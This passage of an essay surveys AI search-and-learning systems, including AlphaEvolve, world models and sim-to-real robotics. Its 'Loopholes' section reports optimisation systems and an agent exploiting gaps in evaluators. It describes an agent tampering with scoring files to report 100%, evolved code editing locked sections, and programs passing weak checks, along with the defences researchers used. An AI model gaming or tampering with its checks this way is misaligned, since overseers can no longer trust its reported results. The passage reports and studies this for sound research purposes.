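### Google's own systems

AlphaEvolve's evaluators for Google's computing systems were less exact than those for mathematical problems. To improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres, AlphaEvolve used a simulator based on historical snapshots of workloads. Google then tested the best rule on more recent data and introduced it across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources that would otherwise sit idle. A mistake would have done limited harm, because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduling software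 has already found able to run the job.

AlphaEvolve scored versions of a piece of code used in training Gemini by their measured running time on real chips. The new version was 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of another model by 32%. During that search, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts later confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

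These cases count against a strict version of premise 4, that no stand-in is accurate enough to use. A replay of past workloads was accurate enough to find a better rule, and measurements in the real data centres confirmed the gain. But Google had detailed records of a process it controlled, and the workloads did not react to the new rule as a business rival might.

### The work of writing an evaluator

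Before the search can start, someone has to turn the goal into a score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, and preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. The choice of score made a large difference. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because it also rewarded near misses.

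*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They typically started with short trial runs and corrected the set-up before beginning runs that lasted several days. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. The search soon stalled because the number of hyperplanes alone didn't show whether a new idea was getting closer to a solution. The mathematician discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges with the AlphaEvolve team, but warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team therefore suggested a heavy penalty for every edge missed.

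Expert advice also helped in other ways. On a problem in finite geometry, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction until Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible. It then found several constructions of that size, although the hint did not include a method. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

### Loopholes

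Search also finds mistakes in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" that arose, for example, when a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points. A function that dips below zero between those points gets full marks. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, a mathematician found that a program had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. The software included an AI critic that looked for known loopholes before each run, but new ones still appeared regularly.

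*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two loopholes. The task was to shrink the memory that a language model keeps of text it has already read, by choosing which tokens to keep within a fixed budget. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, exactly the same as with no shrinking. The evolved function returned every token, and the evaluator didn't check how many it kept. The researchers added this check and corrected the programs. In a later run, they used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, which didn't enforce the markers they had put on locked code. The search changed that code, so they discarded the result.

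An agent with access to the scoring files can bypass the task. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tested this by removing the protection from these files. The agent immediately tampered with the evaluator, and the run reported 100% on every measure. The normal set-up runs each evaluation in a sealed container and restores the scoring files after every step. This prevents tampering, but it doesn't help if the evaluator itself has a gap, such as the missing token count.

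A single false success can also spoil the rest of a run, because the search uses high-scoring programs as parents for new ones. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore has a second agent read each candidate's code and exclude apparent cheats from the pool of parents. People can also spot false successes by looking at the results. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the mathematician Gergely Bérczi says AlphaEvolve's visualizations made it feasible to notice when a perfect score came from a weak set of tests.

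Even without any trick, a program may fit the examples used for scoring and do worse on new ones. Google researchers saw this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where they used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They typically began with a small run, found that results on held-out data lagged behind the scores, and debugged the evaluation before starting a larger run. They also averaged each candidate's score over several training runs to reduce noise.

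In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overfitting on programming-contest problems with public and hidden tests. Two of the four systems they studied overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points while its public score rose.

### Three requirements, three years later

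Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch worked best with an efficient evaluator, a score that measures degrees of improvement, and a program skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. They excluded theorem proving because it was unclear how to give an unfinished proof an informative score.

AlphaEvolve has greatly relaxed the first requirement, since a single evaluation can take hours. The second still matters for evolutionary search, as the cylinders and hyperplanes show, but AlphaProof has since learned to prove theorems from Lean's accept-or-reject verdicts. Georgiev and colleagues also combined the two systems. AlphaEvolve found new three-dimensional Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, a version of Gemini for hard reasoning problems, then proved a formula for the size of one of them, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional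 proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

General coding agents have weakened the third requirement. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on scheduling and routing problems and let them decide what to change. The agents often matched or beat systems with a fixed evolutionary procedure, although OpenEvolve did better on some problems. Starting from scratch, they beat the human-designed programs on a relatively simple scheduling problem but were far behind expert programs on harder ones.

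The agents also improved a leading program for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, but Lv and colleagues got at least as large a gain by adjusting a parameter. Similarly, in mathematics, Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of evolutionary runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 cases the result equalled or beat the best program of the whole run. Some of the late progress in evolutionary runs is therefore ordinary tuning, which simpler methods can do with much less computation.

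### Experiments that return a score

Novikov and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve's main limitation was that it needed an automated evaluator, which ruled out tasks requiring manual experiments. Robotic laboratories can remove this obstacle for some tasks by running the experiment and returning a measurement. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several systems that already do this, including one that uses measured reaction yields to choose the next reaction conditions.

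The largest example comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture of cell contents and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 wrote the recipes, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. The robots mixed and incubated the ingredients, and an instrument measured how brightly the test protein glowed, which shows how much of it there was. GPT-5 used these results to design the next round.

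Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. (The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives more than 36,000.) The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

The measurements were noisier than any score in FunSearch. The laboratory tested each recipe four times per plate, and early on the results for the same recipe often varied by more than 40%. Staff changed some ingredients so the robots could dispense them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA between rounds, and later gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. The $698 figure comes from that paper rather than a side-by-side test. It is therefore unclear how much of the 40% cost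 reduction was due to GPT-5.

The score was also a stand-in for the real goal. The robots worked mostly with tiny wells, but the record was for small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. Of the six best recipes, the cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the wells, 0.29 grams per litre. The recipe that produced the most in the wells, 0.78 grams per litre, was fifth cheapest in tubes, although that measurement was very uncertain. Smith and colleagues therefore retested promising recipes in tubes by hand.

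OpenAI adds that the results cover only one protein and one production system. A smaller experiment suggests the approach can also work for other tasks. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match target colours in six unattended runs of 48 attempts each. A language model needed fewer attempts than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment.

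Physical experiments are still much slower than programs. Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 160 recipes a day on average, while AlphaZero played more than a thousand training games of chess a second. GPT-5 could manage with so few attempts partly because it had already learned a lot of biochemistry, and it wrote its first recipes without seeing any examples. The task was also replayable, since the robots could fill hundreds of wells from the same stock of ingredients and produce results in about a day.

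## Learned models of the environment in place of known rules

The rules of chess are easy to write as code, but nobody has written such code for a kitchen full of loose objects or for an unfamiliar website's response to a click. A system can instead learn a world model, a network that learns from recorded experience to predict what the environment will do next. Search or training then runs on these predictions.

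### One step of planning in MuZero

Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero three networks, which together replace AlphaZero's simulator and its single network:

- The representation network h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screen images of an Atari video game, into a hidden state s⁰, which is a long list of numbers.
- The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (r¹, s¹) = g(s⁰, a¹).
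- The prediction network f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value: (p, v) = f(s).

In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, h compresses the recent images into s⁰, and f gives a probability for each direction. If the search picks "left", g returns a reward of 10 for eating a dot and a new hidden state s¹, which f values at 200 points. MuZero discounts later points by a factor of 0.997 per step, so this simulation estimates the return from "left" as 10 + 0.997 × 200 = 209.4. The search adds this estimate to its running average for "left" and begins the next simulation. To look further ahead, it passes s¹ and a second action to g.

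None of these steps produces a picture of the maze, because the search doesn't need one. Like AlphaZero's search, it chooses moves using average returns, probabilities and visit counts, and the returns depend only on rewards and values. Two models that give the same rewards, values and probabilities will therefore lead to the same move, even if one of them leaves out the colour of the ghosts. In training, the software passes five real actions in a row through g. It then adjusts all three networks so that the predicted rewards match the observed ones, the values match how the game continued, and the probabilities match the search's, without ever comparing a hidden state with the real screen.

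In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero, despite using a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. It still kept up with AlphaZero's search on the true rules, so the learned model remained useful in searches far larger than those in training.

On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier system, R2D2, reached 1,921% without a model. More search improved scores less than it did in Go, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the model was less accurate for Atari.

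MuZero still trained in the actual game, which provided the real results and a list of legal moves at the start of each search. It had no such list deeper in the search tree, but it quickly learned not to propose illegal moves because they never occurred in its training games. It also needed 20 billion frames of play per Atari game, or more than ten years at 60 frames a second.

### From ten years of play to two hours

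EfficientZero is a version of MuZero that learns each Atari game from two hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean score of 194% of the human level and a median of 109%, so it beat the human testers on about half the games.

A reward is a single number, often zero, and two hours of rewards are too little to learn how a game works. Ye and colleagues' most important change was therefore to also train the predicted hidden state to match the one that h computes from the actual next screen. This target, which MuZero did not use, gives the network hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, for example, it is hard to predict in which frame a player will miss the ball, but easy to see that a motionless paddle will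 miss it eventually. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control, such as moving simulated robot joints, with 50,000 to 200,000 real interactions per task.

The Dreamer systems use a world model to train a policy, and then act without search. In DreamerV3, each simulated rollout starts from a recorded situation and lasts 16 steps, and a value function estimates the rewards that would follow. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first system to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum of easier tasks. *DayDreamer* (2022) applied an earlier version of Dreamer to real robots, with no physics simulator. A four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour, and two robot arms learned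 to pick up and place objects in 8 to 10 hours.

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without acting in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then trained the policy only inside that model. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, the policy made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The iron pickaxe rate was 11% for an agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the recordings.

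Getting a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so even a 0.7% success rate is notable for a policy that had never interacted with the game. The world model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves. Still, a person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested.

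| System | Task | Real experience |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | One Atari game | 20 billion frames, over ten years of play |
| MuZero, data-saving version | One Atari game | 200 million frames, about 39 days |
| EfficientZero | One Atari game | 2 hours |
| DreamerV3 | Minecraft diamonds | Up to 100 million steps, about 58 days |
| DayDreamer | Walking, on a real robot | 1 hour |
| Dreamer 4 | Minecraft diamonds | 2,541 hours of other people's play |

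### Video models for training robots

Generative world models produce video of what a robot's camera would show after each action. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, used them to train policies from scratch, without demonstrations. A robot arm learned to push a T-shaped block into position using a model built from 4 hours of recordings, a four-legged robot learned to push a cube into a goal using one built from 12 hours, and a humanoid learned to lift a box by its handle using one built from 20.9 hours. All three policies then worked on the real robots without further training.

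Most other projects start with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations and improve it inside the model. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), this raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WorldSample* (2026) added a world model to a robot's real-world practice. Average success on five tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for an established method without a world model. On two of the tasks, the robot reached 95% with a third to a half fewer real-world steps.

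The gains depend on the quality of the model. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained a world model on 80 real robot attempts and then corrected its physical behaviour. Training in the corrected model improved real-world success by 20 percentage points, 12 more than training in the uncorrected one. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared a new world model, WorldSync, with an older one. WorldSync improved the policy on all four real tasks, while the older model failed to improve it or made it worse on box packing and pen collection. Each success rate comes from only 25 trials, so the smallest gap between the two models, 12 points, amounts to three trials. WorldSync's consistent advantage across the tasks is therefore better evidence than any single figure.

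### Language models as simulators

For software agents, the world model can be a language model that generates what a website or tool would return. *WebWorld* (2026) describes the basic method of training a language model to predict the next browser state from an instruction and the history of states and actions.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to train a web agent. The simulator describes what a click would change on the page, then applies the change to a text version of the page. Training on a mix of these simulated pages and recorded real sessions raised the agent's success rate from 15.8% to 31.0% on WebArena, a set of self-hosted test sites. On 13 live websites, including Amazon and Google Maps, its average success rate rose from about 28.5% to 35.4%, although it did slightly worse on GitHub. When the simulator was a general-purpose language model with no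 special training, the average on the live sites was 28.6%, almost the same as at the start. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the simulator had learned about websites, and not just from the agent's additional training or the recorded sessions.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and phone apps, and draws on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The larger version's predictions had the highest fidelity score of the models tested, but that score was only 58.7 out of 100, and it fell to 37.8 on search. An agent trained in its simulated office and coding workflows still improved from 47.9 to 55.0 on one benchmark and from 65.4 to 69.7 on another.

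A simulator also needs information about the environment it simulates. When the Qwen team trained an agent to use software tools without giving the simulator the database contents or the permissions that applied, the agent's score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator had that information and training included deliberate obstacles such as intermittent errors, the score rose to 36.1.

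The most surprising result was in web search, where the team invented 1,000 small worlds, each with its own database of made-up facts, and used the language model to simulate the search engine. After 60 training steps, an agent trained in these worlds had improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, which requires collecting facts from the real web. An agent trained with a live search engine had reached 45.6.

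The simulated search engine worked better than the live one because of the ways it was unrealistic. The researchers instructed it to leave full answers out of its result snippets, so the agent had to open pages, and its page readings rose from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The agent on the live engine often found enough in the snippets, and its readings fell to 1.5. Invented facts also prevented the agent from answering from memory. A simulator can therefore be useful for training because it differs from reality, as long as the difference forces the agent to practise something it will need.

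A world model can also help an agent choose its next action, without any training. WebDreamer, for example, simulates several continuations of each candidate action and scores them. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) states its main finding about such methods in its title. Presumably a good tutorial already contains much of what the simulation would reveal.

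### Errors that compound

Even a small error rate per step makes an error likely somewhere in a long rollout. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it predicts all n steps correctly is 0.99ⁿ, or about 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.61 for 50 and 0.13 for 200.

Ding and colleagues' simulator shows how errors accumulate at a realistic error rate. It matched the true outcome for 97% of the actions that changed only part of a page. About 36% of actions led to a new page, and 12% of its predictions for those actions were completely wrong. These figures suggest that roughly 94% of steps were usable, in which case about 72% of five-step rollouts would have no unusable steps, but only 28% of twenty-step ones. In their experiments, training worked best with rollouts of four to five steps, because shorter ones didn't have enough steps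 to complete anything and longer ones accumulated errors.

The independence assumption is often too optimistic, because one wrong prediction can lead to a situation unlike anything in the recordings, where the next prediction is also more likely to be wrong. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that in tasks where a robot touches and moves objects, even small errors can quickly turn into hallucinations. But many errors are harmless. An agent can still learn to check out in a simulated shop with the wrong background colour. MuZero benefits from this by modelling only what affects the choice of move. It also starts every search from a fresh observation, so errors accumulate within a search but not over a whole game.

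### Searching for the model's mistakes

A model can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide for anything that optimizes against it. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. The model rates 999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 0.6. It rates the last one at 0.9, but that plan always fails. A random choice would hit the mistake once in a thousand tries, while the planner picks it every time. *RENEW* (2026) describes this problem, called model exploitation, as the central weakness of learning in a world model: the policy finds transitions that the model gets wrong and earns high returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

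*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their true ranking. Leaving aside trivial cases, a model either ranks all the policies correctly or reverses at least one pair. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the loss will be large. For a looser definition of exploitation, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe, which is a theoretical argument for short rollouts.

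Amigo and colleagues used exploitation to find errors in their models. If a model sometimes lets a box jump into the robot's hand, for instance, a policy trained in it will learn the motion that triggers the jump. They deliberately trained policies that exploited such flaws, ran them on the real robot, and added the recordings to the model's training data. The humanoid needed seven rounds, which produced 4.4 of its 20.9 hours of data. People also explored the models by hand, wearing virtual-reality headsets, to find wrong predictions.

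Fresh data of this kind helps because a policy changes as it learns. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a robot policy closed a drawer 95% of the time after training in a video model updated with new real data. Older real data can also help. Ding and colleagues' agent fell below its starting level when it trained only on simulated pages. It clearly improved when about 40% of the sessions were real, and a larger share added little.

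Another standard remedy is an ensemble, a set of world models trained separately on the same data. Where their predictions disagree, they probably had too little data, and the software can end the rollout there or reduce its reward. This doesn't catch mistakes that all the models share. *HaWMPO* (2026) similarly penalizes stretches of a rollout in which the video model appears to hallucinate. Dreamer 4 instead discourages its policy from moving far from the behaviour it learned from human players, since the world model is most reliable for actions that people took. This also limits how far the policy can improve on those players.

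### Where the experience and the rewards came from

These results show that search-and-learning systems do not need known rules. Search and training have both worked with learned models, and the gains have carried over to real robots and live websites. The results also contradict the general form of premise 4, at least where the missing part is the simulator.

A learned model still needs real experience, even if someone else can provide it. Dreamer 4 relied on people who knew how to play Minecraft, and Qwen-AgentWorld on millions of logged interactions. Such records are much scarcer for an election campaign. A model of voters would need examples of how they reacted to many different campaign decisions, including unusual ones a strategist might want to try. Dwarkesh Patel hopes that future models will rehearse their work in simulations they build themselves, but he calls the idea speculative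 because the whole world is much harder to simulate than a game.

These systems also needed a source of reward. MuZero and EfficientZero got it from the game. Dreamer 4 learned to predict rewards from events logged in the recordings. Amigo and colleagues, for two of their robots, had people label the video frames that showed progress on the task. The Qwen team computed exact answers for its fictional worlds from the databases. DynaWeb had no such source for its simulated rollouts, so a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. A mistake in that judgment would mislead the agent even if every simulated page were perfect.

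## Imperfect simulators in robotics

Robotics has the longest record of training in simulators that everyone involved knows to be wrong. Engineers write most of these simulators by hand, as physics engines that calculate how bodies move and collide. The laws of mechanics are well known, but the numbers that go into them are estimates: the mass of an arm, the grip of a rubber foot, the delay before a motor responds. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the sim-to-real gap as the mismatch between two transitions:

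next simulated state = f_sim(x, u, e)

next real state = f_real(x, u)

Here x is the current state, u is the motor command, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as mass. A policy trained on the first function can fail on the second wherever its actions depend on the difference between them.

### Measuring, randomizing and correcting

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means measuring the real robot and setting e to match. It works best for properties that don't change. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream*, a 2026 newsletter on robot learning, gives the example of a humanoid whose left ankle bushing has worn down by 0.2 millimetres after 1,200 hours of use. A measurement taken on the robot's first day would no longer be accurate.

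Domain randomization avoids the need for exact measurements. At the start of each simulated rollout, the software draws new values for friction, masses and delays from ranges that should be wide enough to include the real values.

Suppose a robot has to push a puck so that it slides one metre along a table. A puck that starts at speed v slides v²/(2μg) metres, where g is 9.81 and μ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator always uses μ = 0.30, training should settle on a speed of 2.43 metres per second. On a real table with μ = 0.36, the same push moves the puck only 0.83 metres.

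If the simulator draws μ from anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40, a policy that always pushes at the same speed cannot be right for the whole range. The speed with the smallest worst-case miss is 2.29 metres per second, which sends the puck a third of a metre too far on the most slippery table and leaves it a third of a metre short on the roughest. On the real table the puck stops at 0.74 metres, so randomization has made this robot worse.

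Training over many tables helps once the policy can take earlier pushes into account, because it can then learn to estimate friction from its own attempts. If a push at 2.29 metres per second sends the puck 0.74 metres, the friction coefficient μ must be about 0.36, and a second push at 2.66 metres per second will send the puck the full metre. But this only works if μ is the same across the whole table. If there were a sticky patch halfway along, a short slide and a long one would imply different values of μ, and the policy would not have trained on any table like that.

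The third method is to learn a correction from real data. Engineers run the robot, record where its behavior differs from the simulator's predictions, and fit a model of the difference. The predicted next state is then f_sim plus a learned error term. A course by NVIDIA, which makes chips and simulation software for robots, teaches a version of this for motors, along with domain randomization and training on a mix of simulated and real data.

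### A cube and a drone

OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known result of domain randomization. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained its policy only in simulation (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. Training began with one fixed set of simulator parameters. Whenever the policy did well at the edge of a parameter's range, such as the lowest friction so far, the software widened that range. The policy also had a memory, and the researchers saw clear signs that it adapted to its conditions during use, as with the second push in the puck example.

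Training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice. On the real robot hand, the policy solved 60% of the Rubik's cubes that needed 15 face rotations, but only 20% of those that needed 26, the most any cube can need. Sensors in the cube reported how far each face had turned. But the hand kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which they had simulated. Training with a wide enough range of simulated errors evidently gives some protection against other kinds of error too.

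The racing drone Swift relied on the third method. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, first trained a policy in simulation and then flew it on the real course. They needed about 50 seconds of recorded flight to model how the drone's motion differed from the simulator's and how far off its camera-based estimate of its position was. They added both errors to the simulator and continued training there.

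Swift then won 15 of 25 drone races against three human champions, including at least half of those against each pilot. Its fastest time for a three-lap race was half a second better than the best human time. The simulator was inexact at the start and probably still was at the end, but the remaining errors were small enough at racing speed on this course, and the designers could check that by flying the course.

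### Walking in 2026

Walking robots now learn mainly in simulation, often with a method that addresses the puck problem. Training can have two phases (Stanford slides, 2026). First, a "teacher" policy learns by reinforcement with access to almost everything in the simulator, including friction, terrain and any push the robot receives. Then a "student" policy learns to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot can sense, such as its recent joint angles and motion-sensor readings. A slipping foot affects these readings, so the student can respond to a slippery floor without measuring friction directly.

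A newer variant needs only one phase. From the start, the policy receives only the inputs the real robot will have, while the value function also receives hidden information from the simulator, such as the forces on the robot's hands. This is possible because the robot needs the value function only during training.

In 2025, the robotics company Figure used simulation to teach its humanoid robot to walk. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company collected years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours, and that the real robot then walked "with no tweaks or changes". Lee says simulation can also teach other skills, including running, jumping and dancing.

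Humanoids are less reliable when they have to walk and handle things at once. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced Google DeepMind's first robot model to control a whole humanoid. In one demonstration, the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf, though Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. According to company figures in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the model succeeds 76.3% of the time when picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor.

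### Lee's hammer

Lee contrasts walking with hammering a nail. The floor is easy to simulate because "the floor doesn't do anything," as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Lee's colleague Kai Williams. A hammer moves in the hand in ways that depend on many small forces and on friction, so a robot trained in a slightly wrong simulator may learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. Lee thinks that most valuable robot tasks are more like hammering than walking, and that nobody can yet simulate a rope, a balloon or a half-full glass of wine well enough to train a robot on them.

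Lee's evidence for the hammer example is weaker than the argument. Lee shows a 2017 clip in which a simulated hand, trained by trial and error, holds a simulated hammer awkwardly. The policy learned this poor grip inside the simulator, so the clip isn't evidence that a policy performs worse when moved from simulation to a real robot. A second policy in the clip, trained with human demonstrations as well as trial and error, holds the hammer better in the same simulator.

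Experiments on real robots provide better support. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes a "last centimeter gap" that remains in tasks involving contact even after domain randomization. When the table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, a robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper, the same policy succeeded in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a stop in 16.7%, even though it had never trained with that gripper. The flexible gripper made a small error in position matter less, which can be easier than removing the error from the simulator.

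Google DeepMind's July results also show how much contact matters. According to Humanoid Guide, its robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the threads first, and a small misalignment ruins the attempt.

The hammer example has at least one counterexample, SimToolReal. According to an online summary by Summify, it trains robots to use tools entirely in simulation, and the robots can use tools they have not trained on, but it depends heavily on accurate tracking of the tool's position. If this holds up, the difficulty is partly one of perception, and simulated forces may be good enough for more tools than Lee assumes.

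### Vedder's simulations of real scenes

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects simulation to prevail in manipulation as well. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robot models will develop as language models did, first through large-scale imitation of people and then through reinforcement learning. Imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and people cannot keep correcting a robot's mistakes for every new task. Vedder proposes "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", which means capturing a real scene, rebuilding it in an ordinary physics engine, training the policy there, and returning the policy to the real robot. "Traditional" distinguishes this from training inside learned video models.

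Vedder is highly confident about this approach but presents it as a research agenda, so its reinforcement-learning part has yet to be shown to work in general. The best support so far is for a related method. *LEGS* (2026) combines a physics engine with realistic 3D reconstructions of scenes and objects to produce simulated demonstrations for a humanoid. The researchers used these to fine-tune three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On three pick-and-place tasks, the resulting policies did at least as well on the real robot as policies fine-tuned on demonstrations by human operators. Adapting the simulated demonstrations to a new scene cost less than a fifteenth as much as collecting human ones.

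The result covers picking objects up and putting them down, which is much easier than tying a knot. The policies learned from simulated examples rather than by trial and error, and the three models had already had general training before the researchers adapted them. Even so, *LEGS* contradicts the view that simulation can teach robots to walk but not to handle objects.

Building each simulation used to take considerable labour, and several groups are trying to automate it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns one physical task into many adjustable simulated versions, though the company has an obvious interest in the approach. In another project, coding agents set up the simulation and write the reward for tasks such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, objects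 that a robot trained this way adapts to the simulator's assumptions instead of to real friction and sensor noise, so somebody still has to test it on hardware. This is the same exploitation problem that occurs with learned world models, and writing the physics by hand does not prevent it.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Dotson (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* that a humanoid running the company's models packed car parts with 96% success in a trial at Mercedes-Benz. The robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that it picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. One model tracked the overall job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved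 the arms and hands.

The companies didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked. If a success means putting one bracket in the right place, a robot handling one bracket a minute would make a mistake about every 25 minutes, which is a lot for a production line. The model's results on other tasks vary widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists rises from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

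Public accounts do not specify how much of the model's training took place in simulation, but most of the data they describe is real. Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot, opens Robot Park* (2026) describes a nearly 90,000-square-foot facility in Austin, Texas, where Apollo 2 robots produce training data for Gemini Robotics, both under human control and autonomously. Apollo 2 robots also collect data at Google DeepMind and at customers, including Mercedes-Benz. Apptronik also uses physics simulations to speed up hardware and algorithm design. Earlier in the project, Mercedes-Benz production staff taught Apollo through remote control and augmented reality, a manager told Assembly.

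The trial therefore seems to support Lee's view that, in manipulation, companies have to pay for real experience when they cannot simulate a task. It provides little evidence about Vedder's proposal, but it suggests that training on real data can be fairly quick once a general model exists. 宋 reports that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, a few weeks of additional training improved performance markedly, and performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

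Real-world robot data is still scarce compared with simulated data. The title of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) mentions more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements. That is over 11 years, less than a thousandth of the simulated experience OpenAI's robot hand had seven years earlier.

### Errors that designers can bracket

In the successes with inexact simulators, the designers knew roughly what was wrong and could either give a range that contained the true value or measure it in a short real test. Errors in friction, mass and delay are of this kind. Premise 4, that no stand-in is accurate enough, is therefore false for walking and drone racing. It is more plausible for soft objects and delicate contact, where the simulator may have the wrong equations as well as the wrong numbers.

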